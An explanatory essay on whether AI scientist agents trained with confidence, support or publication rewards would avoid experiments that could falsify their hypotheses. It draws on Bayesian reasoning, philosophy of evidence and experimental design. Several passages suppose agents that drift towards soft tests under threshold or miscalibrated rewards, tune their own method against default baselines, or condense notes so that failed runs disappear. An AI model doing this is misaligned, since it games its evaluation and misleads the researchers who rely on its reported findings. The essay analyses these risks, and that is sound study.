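# Would Automated Scientists Trained for Confident Conclusions Avoid Falsifying Experiments?

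## What would it mean for an automated scientist to avoid a falsifying experiment?

An AI scientist is a system built on a language model that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, and writes up its conclusions with little human help. A language model is a program trained to continue text, and with the right tools it can also write code and operate laboratory software. The idea of automating science is older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a "Robot Scientist" that two decades ago formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran experiments to test them and interpreted the results, and to its successors Adam and Eve. Eve is still working, and researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models to it. It can now identify questions about brewer's yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate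 the outcomes, according to *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026).

Other AI scientists do machine learning research, so their experiments are programs they run. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents one called The AI Scientist, which generates research ideas, writes and runs the code, analyses the data, drafts the manuscript and then reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

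Ding and colleagues count a system as an autonomous research agent if it, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of research. That action is often an experiment, and the system may have to choose between one that might well show the current hypothesis to be false and one that almost certainly would not.

Developers can shape these choices through reinforcement learning. At each point in a research task, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible next steps, and the software samples one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model so that steps from high-scoring attempts become more likely and steps from low-scoring attempts become less likely. Suppose a model picks experiment A in half its attempts and experiment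 B in the other half, and attempts with B score a little higher on average. After enough rounds, it will probably pick B nearly every time. The training procedure doesn't test whether B scored higher because it was more informative or just because it seldom gave an unwelcome answer.

So a lot depends on how the automated scientist is scored. In mathematics, a program can often check a candidate solution very easily. Checking is harder in biomedicine, where *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes tests that are slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an AI scientist has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. In that situation, a developer may well score something easier to measure than whether the conclusion is true.

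One candidate is a confidence reward, which grows with how certain the agent's final belief is, whichever hypothesis that belief favours. A support reward is given when the result favours one named hypothesis. A publication reward is given when a result is statistically significant (too unlikely, by some conventional threshold, to put down to chance) or when reviewers accept the write-up. ScientistTwo, the system described in Pfister (2026), comes close to using a publication reward. It puts its findings through simulated peer review and rebuttal, and automated reviewers rated its papers higher on average than papers by humans. Revising a paper to satisfy a reviewer is different from training a model on the reviewer's score, but a developer who already has the score would only need to add the training.

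The same result can earn one of these rewards and not another. An agent that finishes its study 99% sure that its own hypothesis is false earns nearly all of the confidence reward and none of the support reward. It earns a publication reward only if the negative finding passes the significance threshold or persuades the reviewers.

### A severe test and a soft test

Suppose a chemist suspects that a compound blocks a certain enzyme, and gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.6 before running any tests. This probability is the prior. The chemist has two tests available, one severe and one soft. The severe test comes out positive with probability 0.9 if the compound blocks the enzyme and 0.1 if it doesn't. For the soft test, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.8. Each of these four numbers is a likelihood, the probability of a result if a given hypothesis is true.

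Bayes' rule turns the prior and the likelihoods into a posterior, the probability the chemist should give the hypothesis after seeing the result. For a positive result it reads:

P(blocks | positive) = P(positive | blocks) × P(blocks) ÷ P(positive)

The denominator adds up both ways of getting a positive, from a compound that blocks and from one that does not. The rule is easier to follow with 100 compounds like this one, of which 60 block the enzyme and 40 are duds. The severe test gives a positive for 54 blockers and 4 duds, so a positive result means a 54/58, or 0.93, probability that the compound blocks the enzyme. It gives a negative for 6 blockers and 36 duds, so after a negative the probability is 6/42, or 0.14. The soft test gives a positive for 57 blockers and 32 duds, so after a positive the probability is only 57/89, or 0.64. It gives a negative for 3 blockers and 8 duds, so after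 a negative the probability is 3/11, or 0.27.

| | Positive if it blocks | Positive if it does not | Posterior after a positive | Posterior after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe test | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Soft test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.27 |

The soft test is not worthless. A negative would more than halve the chemist's confidence. But a negative turns up only 11 times in 100, and four duds out of five get through. A chemist who runs the soft test will most likely see a positive, feel encouraged, and know hardly more than before. (Statisticians measure the difference as expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment is predicted to bring.)

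### Risk and severity

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argues that confirmations are easy to find for nearly any theory if one looks for them, so they should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that could well have failed. His example is Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that light bends near the sun, so that stars beside it should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory, but the 1919 expedition found the shift. Popper contrasts this with the psychology of Freud and Adler. Adler's theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save one by feelings of inferiority, and Popper could think of no human behaviour that would have counted against the theory.

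Popper would not have accepted the 0.93, however. Norton explains in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper held that evidence never supports a theory inductively. In his view, scientists propose conjectures and use only deduction to discard those that experience contradicts. This gives them a reason to want risky tests, but no way to say how risky a given test is.

*Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) sets two conditions for a hypothesis to pass a severe test. The result must agree with the hypothesis, and the test would very probably have given a result that agreed less well if the hypothesis were false. A positive result from either of the chemist's tests meets the first condition, but only the severe test meets the second. If the compound were a dud, the severe test would come out negative with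 probability 0.9, and the soft test with probability 0.2.

Mayo and Spanos attach severity to the whole procedure (this test, this result, this claim), not to the hypothesis alone, so a claim can be probable even if it has been badly tested. If the chemist had started at 0.95, a positive result from the soft test would have raised that to about 0.96, higher than the 0.93 the original chemist reaches after the claim passes the severe test. Almost all of that 0.96 comes from the chemist's prior belief. This is a problem when an agent is rewarded for how certain it ends up, because the reward doesn't depend on where the certainty came from.

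A weakly tested claim can end up guiding medical treatment. *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018) describes clinical trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, in which more than a hundred patients signed up for cancer treatment tailored by a prediction model. According to a student who raised the alarm, the developers had removed more than half of the original samples and validated the model only on those that fitted it best. The model could hardly fail such a validation. When researchers at another cancer centre kept the training data and the test data apart, it predicted no better than chance. Mayo's minimal rule is that one has no evidence for a claim if nothing has been done to rule out the ways it may be false, and by that rule the original validation did not count as a test.

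### What people do when they choose their own tests

The Duke developers had a model to defend, but people with nothing at stake may also pick tests that cannot disprove their hypothesis. The best-known evidence comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, in which 29 psychology students tried to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and was told whether the set obeyed the rule. The students were to announce the rule only once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". A student who suspected "goes up by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 1, 3, 5 would be told each time that the set obeyed the rule. No set that goes up by two could show that the guess was wrong, because every such set is also in increasing order.

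Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of language models on the same task, counts 21 of the 29 students as right in the end. Wason compared each set of numbers a student tried with the reasons the student had written down, then divided the number of sets incompatible with those reasons by the number compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the six who succeeded at once and 0.24 among the 22 who did not. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8 on average against fewer than 4 for the others. Among students who had to announce a second time, the ratio was 0.50 for those who then got it right and 0.19 for those who failed again, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

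Some students kept the same idea and reworded it. After hearing that "add two each time" was wrong, one 19-year-old announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers differed by the same amount, and then that the same number was always added.

Psychologists came to call this confirmation bias, which means seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Wason's figures are weaker support for it than their fame suggests. A group of six is small, and students who think more carefully might both test more widely and guess better, even if the wider testing doesn't improve their guesses. Wason also made the hidden rule much broader than the rules that 2, 4, 6 brings to mind, so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead.

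Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, build their objection on that last point. In their terms, a positive test tries a case that the hypothesis says should work. In Wason's puzzle, a positive test of "goes up by two" can never fail. But if the hidden rule had been "three even numbers", the student who tried 1, 3, 5 as a positive test would have heard no, which would have refuted the guess. If the hidden rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower than the guess, only positive tests could have refuted the guess.

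When a property is rare, a positive test is usually more likely than a negative one to refute a hypothesis about which cases have it. Say that 100 compounds in a library of 1,000 block the enzyme, and the chemist's rule for spotting them picks out 100 compounds, 60 of them correctly. A positive test, on a compound the rule picked, has a 0.4 chance of exposing an error. A negative test, on a compound the rule passed over, has a chance of only about 0.04, because just 40 of those 900 compounds are blockers. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests have this advantage whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property and the hypothesis picks out roughly the right number of them. A preference for positive tests is therefore not in itself a bias. Klayman and Ha think one should look for the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong, and whether those are positive or negative tests depends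 on the problem.

Klayman and Ha do find a failing in some of the studies they review, and it is the same as the chemist's soft test. People judging whether a stranger was an extrovert often chose to ask what the stranger would do to liven up a party, a question that introverts and extroverts answer in much the same way. When better questions were available, though, people tended to choose ones that distinguished the two. They also cite experiments suggesting that people favor positive tests more when each successful outcome earns a reward than when only the final discovery does. This is the human result that bears most directly on reward training, although those people wanted good outcomes and may not have been protecting a belief.

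An AI scientist avoids a falsifying experiment when it chooses a soft test even though a severe one would take no more time or resources. This is narrower than a preference for positive tests. A chemist whose severe test would take a month has a good reason to start with the soft one. The agent's estimate of how likely each test is to expose a false hypothesis also matters. If it wrongly believes the soft test would catch nine duds in ten, it has misjudged the assay, which is a separate fault that needs its own remedy. A single soft choice is weak evidence either way, and a preference that persists over many tasks is better evidence. Reinforcement learning could produce such a preference without any intention to deceive, just by making the more highly rewarded choice more common. To detect it, an outside observer needs to know which experiments the agent ran and ideally which ones it passed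 over. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

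## Can a scientist who updates correctly plan to confirm its own hypothesis?

The soft test comes out positive 89 times in 100, so it may look like a way for the chemist to arrange good news in advance. For a chemist who updates by Bayes' rule, it isn't. Before running a test, the chemist can work out the average posterior it will lead to, weighting each possible posterior by the chance of the result behind it:

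P(blocks | positive) × P(positive) + P(blocks | negative) × P(negative)

= P(blocks and positive) + P(blocks and negative) = P(blocks)

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second works because every run comes out either positive or negative. So the average posterior equals the prior, a result called conservation of expected evidence.

Sixty of the 100 compounds block the enzyme both before and after the test, because a test only sorts the compounds into two piles. With the soft test, the chemist's confidence has an 89% chance of rising slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, and an 11% chance of falling sharply, to 0.27. The average is 0.89 × 0.64 + 0.11 × 0.27, or 0.60. With the severe test, the average is 0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.14, also 0.60. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* describes the general pattern: a small chance of strong evidence in one direction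 has to balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

Suppose a support reward equals the final probability that the compound blocks the enzyme. The chemist expects 0.60 from the soft test, the severe test or running neither, so this reward gives no reason to avoid a severe test or to run one. But conservation fixes only the average final probability. If the reward were instead given for any rise, however small, the chemist would earn it 89% of the time with the soft test and 58% of the time with the severe one.

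### Stopping at a convenient moment

Scientists also choose when to stop. The chemist could repeat the severe test until the probability reaches 0.95, and write up the result that day. Suppose the errors in separate runs are independent and the chemist will do at most 1,000 runs. The whole plan is then one large experiment with a great many possible results, so the average posterior at the end must still be 0.6. Let q be the chance of reaching 0.95. When the chemist gets there, the posterior is at least 0.95, and otherwise it can't be lower than zero, so:

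0.6 ≥ 0.95 × q, and therefore q ≤ 0.6 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63

Nothing in this depends on the number 1,000, so the chance of *ever* reaching 0.95 is at most about 63%.

The chance of reaching 0.95 with a dud is much smaller. At most 63 of the 100 compounds get that far, and no more than about 5% of those can be duds, because a correct posterior of 0.95 leaves only a 5% chance that the hypothesis is false. That makes about 3 of the 40 duds, or 8%. The severe test in fact does better than this. Reaching 0.95 takes two more positives than negatives, and only one dud in 81 ever manages that. If the chemist settles for 0.93, one extra positive is enough. All 60 blockers get there eventually, along with one dud in nine, which makes 64.4 compounds in 100. That is exactly the ceiling, 0.6 ÷ 0.931. (A researcher who checks a p-value after each run and stops at the first significant one has no such ceiling.)

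Even a stopping rule that is certain to be met doesn't let a scientist who updates correctly guarantee confirmation. In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow imagines someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who keeps tossing it until heads are in the lead. Heads are sure to take the lead eventually, but if they first do so at 50 heads and 49 tails, the result is evidence that the coin is fair. If the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, this sequence favours the fair coin by about six to one. A lead after the first toss favours bias, but only by 1.2 to 1.

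The worry about stopping rules goes back at least to 1959, according to *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023), when Peter Armitage remarked that a researcher who thinks stopping rules have no bearing on the evidence could, under the right circumstances, keep sampling until the data supported a conclusion chosen beforehand. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) showed that such foregone conclusions are impossible if the prior is countably additive. This means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. As Fletcher restates the result, the chance that a hypothesis's probability ever rises to k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Going from 0.6 to 0.95 multiplies the probability by 1.58, which again gives an upper limit of 63%.

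Foregone conclusions become possible again if the prior is only finitely additive, meaning that the adding-up rule holds for finite lists but not for infinite ones. Such a prior can treat all positive whole numbers alike, giving each probability zero. Suppose two numbers are drawn this way and sealed in separate envelopes. By symmetry, the second number is larger with probability one half. If the first envelope is opened and contains 17, the second number is now larger with probability one, because only 17 numbers are no larger than 17 and each has probability zero. Any other number in the first envelope would have led to the same conclusion, and opening the second envelope first would have led to the opposite one. Someone with this prior can therefore choose the conclusion by choosing which envelope to open first. An agent that compares a finite list of hypotheses avoids this problem, but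 the flat priors that statisticians sometimes use for convenience can reintroduce it.

Fletcher still thinks the stopping rule should count as part of the evidence, and agrees with Mayo that the more important problem is a high, though not certain, chance of error. In one of Fletcher's examples, either 50% or 60% of a population of fruit flies have white eyes. A researcher catches flies one at a time and stops as soon as the flies caught so far favour 60%, or after seven flies. If the true figure is 50%, the researcher has a 73% chance of stopping with evidence for 60%, compared with 50% for someone who catches a single fly.

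This high error rate is compatible with conservation. If both proportions start with a probability of 0.5, a white-eyed first fly raises the probability of the 60% hypothesis only to 0.55. If white-eyed flies never outnumber the others over seven flies, it ends at 0.41 or lower. The stopping rule makes a series of fair observations resemble the soft test, with frequent small rises and rarer, larger falls. A Bayesian who reports "the data support 60%" will often mislead readers, which reporting "0.55" would avoid.

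Some of the disagreement is about what "Bayesians can handle optional stopping" means. *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) separates three claims made in those words. The first is that the posterior is the same whichever rule ended the study. The second, about calibration, is that the hypothesis is true in about 95% of studies that end with a posterior of 0.95. The third, about error rates, is that there is a limit on how often strong evidence will count against a true hypothesis. Fletcher's flies contradict none of these claims, because the evidence they provide is so weak.

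### Asking only friendly sources

A scientist might choose which evidence to look at, rather than when to stop collecting it. In a passage that Salow quotes, Parfit suggests this could work for people who want to believe in God. They might read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. They could still respond rationally to everything they read, and would only be lowering the risk of meeting a good argument for atheism.

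Salow argues that a scientist who updates correctly cannot knowingly plan to confirm its own hypothesis. Salow calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if the investigator, given the initial evidence, should expect the inquiry to increase the support for that claim on average. The definition concerns the evidence gathered, not the resulting beliefs, because otherwise hypnosis would also count as a biased inquiry.

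Salow compares the reader to a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but the juror knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts and could find some even if the defendant were innocent. So the juror should become more confident that the defendant is guilty only if the case is stronger than expected. Similarly, a reader who picks up a creationist book expects it to contain facts that are awkward for evolutionary theory. If those facts are less awkward than expected, the book is evidence *for* evolution.

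The same thing happens in the laboratory. Suppose an assistant runs the severe test five times and hands over one positive result if there is any. A blocker will nearly always produce at least one positive in five runs, but so will 41% of duds. A chemist who knows about the arrangement and receives a positive should therefore raise the probability that the compound is a blocker to 0.79, not 0.93. If the assistant hands over nothing, the chemist should be almost certain that the compound is a dud. The chemist's average probability across the two outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.60.

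This is a strong reply to Parfit for ideal reasoners. Salow concedes that people generally give too little weight to how their evidence was selected, so reading only friendly books may well change what they believe. But that change would depend on a mistake in their reasoning, and Parfit's readers were supposed to reason without mistakes.

### Investigations that cannot lose

Salow builds on Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me*, which discusses what Titelbaum calls no-lose investigations. The investigator starts without justification for a claim, knows that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true, and knows that it will not justify the claim's opposite. In one example, a king has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The king will hear much the same stories either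 way, so in the chemist's terms both likelihoods are 1. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the king could learn anything from the stories, even if they happen to be true.

Another example, which Titelbaum takes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, is closer to scientific practice. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge has matched the tank. After many readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. According to some theories of knowledge, each step is justified as long as the gauge works. But no reading could have counted against the gauge, because her only evidence about the tank came from the gauge itself. An AI scientist would repeat her mistake if it wrote its own measurement script and then judged the script accurate because its results always agreed with conclusions drawn from them.

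Titelbaum holds that a correct theory of justification will not allow no-lose investigations, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss. Under theories that allow them, people can gain justification from a source without being able to tell when it has failed to provide any.

### Does one always know what one's evidence is?

Salow turns this into the access principle, which says that a person's evidence always settles what is and isn't part of it. Many philosophers reject this principle. They think that someone who looks at a red wall in good light can have the fact that it is red as evidence, but that someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp has only the fact that it looks red, and can't tell that this is all they have.

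Salow imagines a person who worries about being unpopular and asks a friend who knows the truth to paint a white wall red if the person is popular, and otherwise to shine a red light on it. If these philosophers were right, looking at the wall would give the person conclusive evidence of being popular if that were true, and no evidence at all if it were not. The plan could never produce bad news, which is plainly absurd, because the wall looks the same in both cases. Salow concludes that in both cases the person's evidence is only that the wall looks red.

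The link with conservation is exact, given a few idealisations. The two-line derivation needs results that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, as "positive" and "negative" do. Bodies of evidence meet this condition if the access principle holds. Otherwise they can overlap, and Salow shows how to turn any failure of the principle into a biased inquiry. Salow calls the principle radical and grants that some readers will instead keep their view of evidence and accept that biased inquiry is possible. Salow thinks the best reason to do so starts from the idea that only truths can be evidence. A rational person may believe something false and so mistake it for evidence.

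Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, takes the argument in that direction, using a stricter notion of bias than Salow's. An updating plan is biased if the agent can be sure beforehand that following it will raise the probability of some claim. In Das's example, someone is about to look at and smell a wall, and is 99% confident that it is both red and made of sandalwood. The other possibilities are two tricks that never occur together, each with a 0.5% chance: the wall is white sandalwood under a red light, or it is ordinary red wood with sandalwood perfume on it.

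If the wall is genuine, sight and smell together rule out both tricks, and the probability rises to 1. If it's white sandalwood, smell rules out the ordinary wood, but sight establishes nothing, so the probability rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.995. The same happens with perfumed red wood. So the person becomes more confident in every case, including the two in which the claim is false.

Salow has a case with the same structure, involving a wall and a bird call, and takes its absurdity as a reason to accept the access principle. Das keeps the externalist view of evidence and gives up the idea that free evidence is always worth having. Suppose the person must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is genuine and a sure 0.9925. Before looking, the person should prefer the sure payment, because the bet is worth only 0.99, but after looking, the person will always prefer the bet. Someone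 who can foresee this should choose before looking and refuse the free evidence. Das reports that Dorst would block the example by requiring that two possible bodies of evidence never overlap unless one contains the other. The person's evidence in the two trick cases would then have to rule out some of the ways the wall could be genuine, and Das objects that nothing the person sees or smells could do that.

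Whether conservation holds for an automated scientist depends largely on what it records. If it records that the instrument displayed a positive, and has sensible likelihoods for that display, then its possible records exclude each other and conservation holds. In Das's example, an agent that recorded "looks red, smells of sandalwood" would stay at 0.99, because it was certain of that record all along. But an agent that records "the wall is red" or "the compound binds the enzyme", as though the instrument could not be wrong, could become surer with every run, however many of the displays were false.

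### Where the protection runs out

Salow's claim that biased inquiry is impossible excludes three kinds of case, and each of them breaks a different part of the derivation.

Known flaws in updating are one kind. Salow imagines someone who prints the arguments for a claim in a handsome font and the arguments against it in Comic Sans, knowing that the handsome ones will seem more convincing. This can shift the average belief, because the final belief is no longer the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. A reader who mistakes a soft test for a severe one can be manipulated in the same kind of way.

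Salow also excludes actions that are themselves evidence for the claim. A person who takes up smoking becomes more likely to develop lung cancer before any doctor examines them. AI scientists that do machine learning research can easily end up in this position. For example, an agent might hypothesize that a new method will beat an older one in its own comparison. If it spends days adjusting the new method and leaves the old one on its default settings, it makes the hypothesis more probable before running the comparison. Conservation still holds from that point on, but from the higher prior. If the agent then reports that the new method is better in general, the comparison was a soft test of that broader claim.

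A plan to confirm one's own hypothesis can also work if the planner later loses information. In Salow's example, someone asks a friend to tell them in a year that they are popular, knowing that they will have forgotten the request by then. The same can happen with the assistant who hands over one positive out of five runs. If the chemist forgets the arrangement and takes the result for an ordinary positive, their posterior will be 0.93 instead of 0.79. If the assistant returns with nothing, the forgetful chemist stays at 0.60. The average posterior is now 0.85, so the plan works. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent working on a long study may have to condense its notes. If the summary includes the positive run but leaves out the four failures, the agent has lost the same information as the chemist, even though no one planned it.

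An agent that avoids all this can't expect to gain support for its hypothesis by choosing a favourable test, as long as its hypotheses and likelihoods cover what might happen. Salow's proof also assumes that no new possibilities come to light during the inquiry, which is a demanding assumption for research. But the agent's expectation is based on its own probabilities, while reinforcement learning averages the reward over what actually happens. Suppose the agent gives each of its hypotheses a prior of 0.6 when only 30 in 100 are true. It would expect an average posterior of 0.60 from either of the chemist's tests, but the actual average would be 0.58 with the soft test and 0.41 with the severe one. A reward equal to the posterior would then train the agent towards soft tests, even if it applied Bayes' rule correctly in every study. If 90 in 100 of its hypotheses were true, the averages would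 be 0.62 with the soft test and 0.79 with the severe one, and the same reward would favour severe tests.

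## Which experiments does a confidence reward favour when beliefs are accurate?

A support reward equal to the posterior gives the chemist the same average, 0.60, from the severe test and the soft one. A confidence reward does not. Suppose it equals the final probability of whichever answer the chemist then favours. After the severe test, the chemist is 0.93 sure of a blocker if the result is positive and 0.86 sure of a dud if it is negative. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the average reward is:

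0.58 × 0.93 + 0.42 × 0.86 = 0.90

The soft test leaves the chemist either 0.64 sure of a blocker or 0.73 sure of a dud, so its average is:

0.89 × 0.64 + 0.11 × 0.73 = 0.65

Running neither test earns 0.60. So if an agent's beliefs are accurate, this reward should teach it to choose the severe test, which could well prove its hypothesis false, rather than avoid it. The severe test comes out against the hypothesis 42% of the time, and those runs earn almost as much as the others.

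This happens because the confidence reward is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Plotted against the probability that the compound blocks the enzyme, the reward forms a V, with 1 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. By conservation of expected evidence, the probabilities the chemist might hold after a test average to the present one. Averaging a convex reward over those probabilities never gives less than the present reward, and a wider spread usually gives more. The support reward is a straight line, so its average is the same whatever the spread.

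Under any other convex reward too, the soft test's expected reward can't be higher than the severe test's, whatever the prior. The soft test is equivalent to the severe test with a careless assistant recording the results. If the assistant wrote down 78% of the severe test's negatives as positives, and 3% of its positives as negatives, the chemist would see positives and negatives exactly as often as with the soft test, whether or not the hypothesis was true. Seeing the original result can only spread the chemist's probabilities further, which never lowers the expected value of a convex reward.

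In this example, a wrong prior doesn't make the confidence reward favour soft tests, as it can with a support reward. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.6 when only 30 in 100 are true, its confidence still averages 0.88 with the severe test and 0.65 with the soft one. Either result of the severe test leaves the agent more confident than either result of the soft test would.

Rewarding the agent for reaching a confidence threshold is riskier. Suppose the reward is 1 for ending at least 95% sure of either answer and 0 otherwise, and the agent already gives its hypothesis a probability of 0.96. It would lose the reward if either test came back negative. It keeps the reward 94% of the time with the soft test, 87% of the time with the severe one, and always if it stops testing. A threshold reward isn't convex, and once the agent has passed the threshold, its safest policy is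 to avoid tests that could falsify its hypothesis.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this result in 1967. In the standard theory of rational choice, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The theorem compares two averages:

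Σ P(result) × (best expected payoff given that result) ≥ best expected payoff with no result

On the left, the agent picks the best action after seeing the result, while on the right it must pick one before seeing it. An agent that has seen the result can still do whatever it would have done without it, so looking first can't lower its expected payoff. The chemist's confidence reward fits this pattern, where the action is naming an answer and the payoff is 1 if that answer is right. The chemist names the right answer 60 times in 100 with no test, 65 with the soft test and 90 with the severe one.

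The theorem assumes that the evidence is free, that the agent updates correctly on it, and that the possible bodies of evidence do not overlap. The sandalwood wall example in *The Value of Biased Information* breaks the last assumption, so someone could have a reason to refuse a free look at the wall.

The left side is strictly larger only if some result would change the action. If the chemist had started at 0.95, even a negative result from the severe test would only lower the probability to 0.68. The chemist would say "blocker" either way, and the expected certainty would be 0.95 with either test or with none. A confidence reward of this kind therefore gives an agent with a strong, accurate belief no reason either to run the severe test or to avoid it, and the agent would not run it if doing so took any effort.

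### Counting information in bits

A measure without this flat region dates from 1956, when Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information gain. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The chemist's 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Expected information gain can take two forms, which always give the same answer:

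EIG = H(hypothesis) − average H(hypothesis, once the result is known)

EIG = H(result) − average H(result, once the true hypothesis is known)

| | Uncertainty about the hypothesis | The same after the test, on average | Uncertainty about the result | The same if the truth were known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe test | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Soft test | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

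By this measure, the severe test is worth about 13 times as much as the soft one. At a prior of 0.95, where both tests had zero value under the V-shaped reward, the severe test is worth 0.12 bits and the soft test 0.01 bits.

The second form shows that an informative experiment must have a result that is hard to predict because the chemist doesn't know which hypothesis is true. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Twenty Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden target by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Suppose the player knows the target is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is he European?" is hard to predict (0.97 bits of uncertainty) but would be fairly clear if the player knew who the man was (0.17 bits), so the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is nearly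 as hard to predict (0.89 bits), but for most famous men the player would have to guess even after learning who they are (0.88 bits), so the question gains only 0.01 bits. "Was he born in Antarctica?" gains almost nothing because the player can already predict that the answer is no.

With two hypotheses and two results, the calculation takes a few lines. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, explain why it is usually much harder. The formula needs the overall probability of each result, which is an average over all the hypotheses. If the result is a continuous measurement, the software has to simulate many results and, for each one, average over many simulated hypotheses. With the standard nested method, reducing the mean squared error to a hundredth takes about 1,000 times as much computing, versus 100 times for an ordinary simulated average.

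In a series of experiments, the software has to repeat all this after every result. With the usual method, it also plans only one step ahead. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of cutting a line into three parts that are as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but a first cut there rules out the best pair of cuts, at one third and two thirds.

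### Training a network to choose

Foster and colleagues do the expensive part before the experiment starts. They train a neural network that takes in the experiments and results so far and puts out the next experiment. The training takes place in simulation. The software draws a hypothesis θ₀ from the prior and treats it as the truth, lets the network choose a series of experiments, and simulates their results. This produces a history h. The software then draws L more hypotheses from the prior as decoys and gives the history a score:

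score = log [ p(h | θ₀) ÷ average of p(h | θ₀), p(h | θ₁), …, p(h | θ_L) ]

The numerator is the probability of this history if the true hypothesis holds. The denominator is the average probability of the same history across the truth and the decoys. It is used in place of the overall probability, which takes a lot of computation. Suppose there are three decoys, and the history has probability 0.4 under the truth and 0.1, 0.1 and 0 under the decoys. The average is 0.15, the ratio is 2.7, and the score is 1.4 bits. If the history were as likely under every decoy as under the truth, the score would be 0. If it were impossible under every decoy, the score would be 2 bits, the maximum with three decoys.

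On average, the score never exceeds the true information gain of the whole series, so it is called a contrastive lower bound. The average approaches the true gain as the number of decoys grows. The network can't raise its average score by becoming sure of the wrong answer, because the score depends on how well the history fits the hypothesis that actually produced it.

In one test, the network had to find two hidden signal sources using 30 measurements. It learned to search in a spiral until it picked up a strong signal, then measure repeatedly nearby. Foster and colleagues estimate that it gained at least 10.9 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while a conventional step-by-step method gained at most 9.1. The network took 0.05 seconds to choose all 30 measurements, and the conventional method took about two and a half hours. Later researchers have trained similar networks by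 reinforcement learning, splitting the score into a reward for each experiment.

### Training language models on information gain

A language model can both propose experiments in words and supply the probabilities needed to rate them. BED-LLM uses a model for both tasks without any training. The model suggests possible targets, drops those that conflict with earlier answers, proposes several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain according to its own predictions. Choudhury and colleagues report that this raised success at Twenty Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for a question. But they had to treat the remaining targets as equally likely, because the models' own probabilities were heavily concentrated on a few of them.

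Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained this behaviour into the model so that it no longer has to do the calculation during the game. Their method, ASIG, adds the expected information gain of each question, according to the model's own predictions, to a game reward of +5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other turn. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) more than doubled its success rate, while one with 14 billion improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Hartmann and colleagues haven't yet separated the effects of the two rewards, so some or even most of the improvement may come from the game reward.

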